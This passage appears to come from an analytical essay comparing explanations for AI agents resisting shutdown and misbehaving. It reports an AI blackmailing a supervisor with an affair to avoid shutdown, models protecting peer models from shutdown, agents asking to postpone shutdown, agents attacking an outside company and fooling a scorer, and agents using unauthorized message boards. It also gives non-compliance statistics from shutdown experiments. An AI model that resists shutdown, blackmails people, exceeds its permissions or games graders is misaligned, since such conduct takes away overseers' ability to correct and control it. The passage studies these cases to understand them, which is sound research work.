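*Imitation of human text* is most plausible as an explanation when a test resembles fiction. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad discusses, Claude 4 read invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A model could have learned that plot from thrillers. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects cases in which models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive, and imitation might account for some of these too. It explains DeepMind's results less well, because Gemini complied every time even in the most story-like version of that experiment, where it was threatened with replacement by a newer model.

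Instructions to finish a task explain most of what Palisade and DeepMind observed and part of what Biyani and colleagues observed. They don't explain the Hugging Face attack well, since the agents' instructions didn't include attacking an outside company or fooling a scorer.

*Direct reinforcement* fits that incident better. If working around obstacles often earned reward, training would have made it more common, whether or not the model reasoned about why it helps. The reasoning about graders that spread during o3's training could have spread the same way. Greenblatt, citing an OpenAI presentation, notes that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, but the investigation didn't cover those earlier events. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Until someone checks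 this for the incident, direct reinforcement remains a reasonable guess.

*Instrumental reasoning* clearly occurs in some of these cases, because the agents wrote it down. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its finished fix was "complete and unsubmitted". This doesn't rule out the other explanations, because an instruction can supply the goal and training can strengthen the habit of reasoning toward it.

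One comparison in the ShutdownMod data comes close to distinguishing instrumental reasoning from a habit of continuing. Most of the requests just told the model to stop, but one said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the result. Continuing then serves no purpose, and this request had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three collections. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. An agent that keeps running only to finish its task would behave this way, but so would one that follows its latest instructions. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer had the lowest rate instead. A more informative test would make stopping the only way to complete the task, then repeat the comparison on versions of the same model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.
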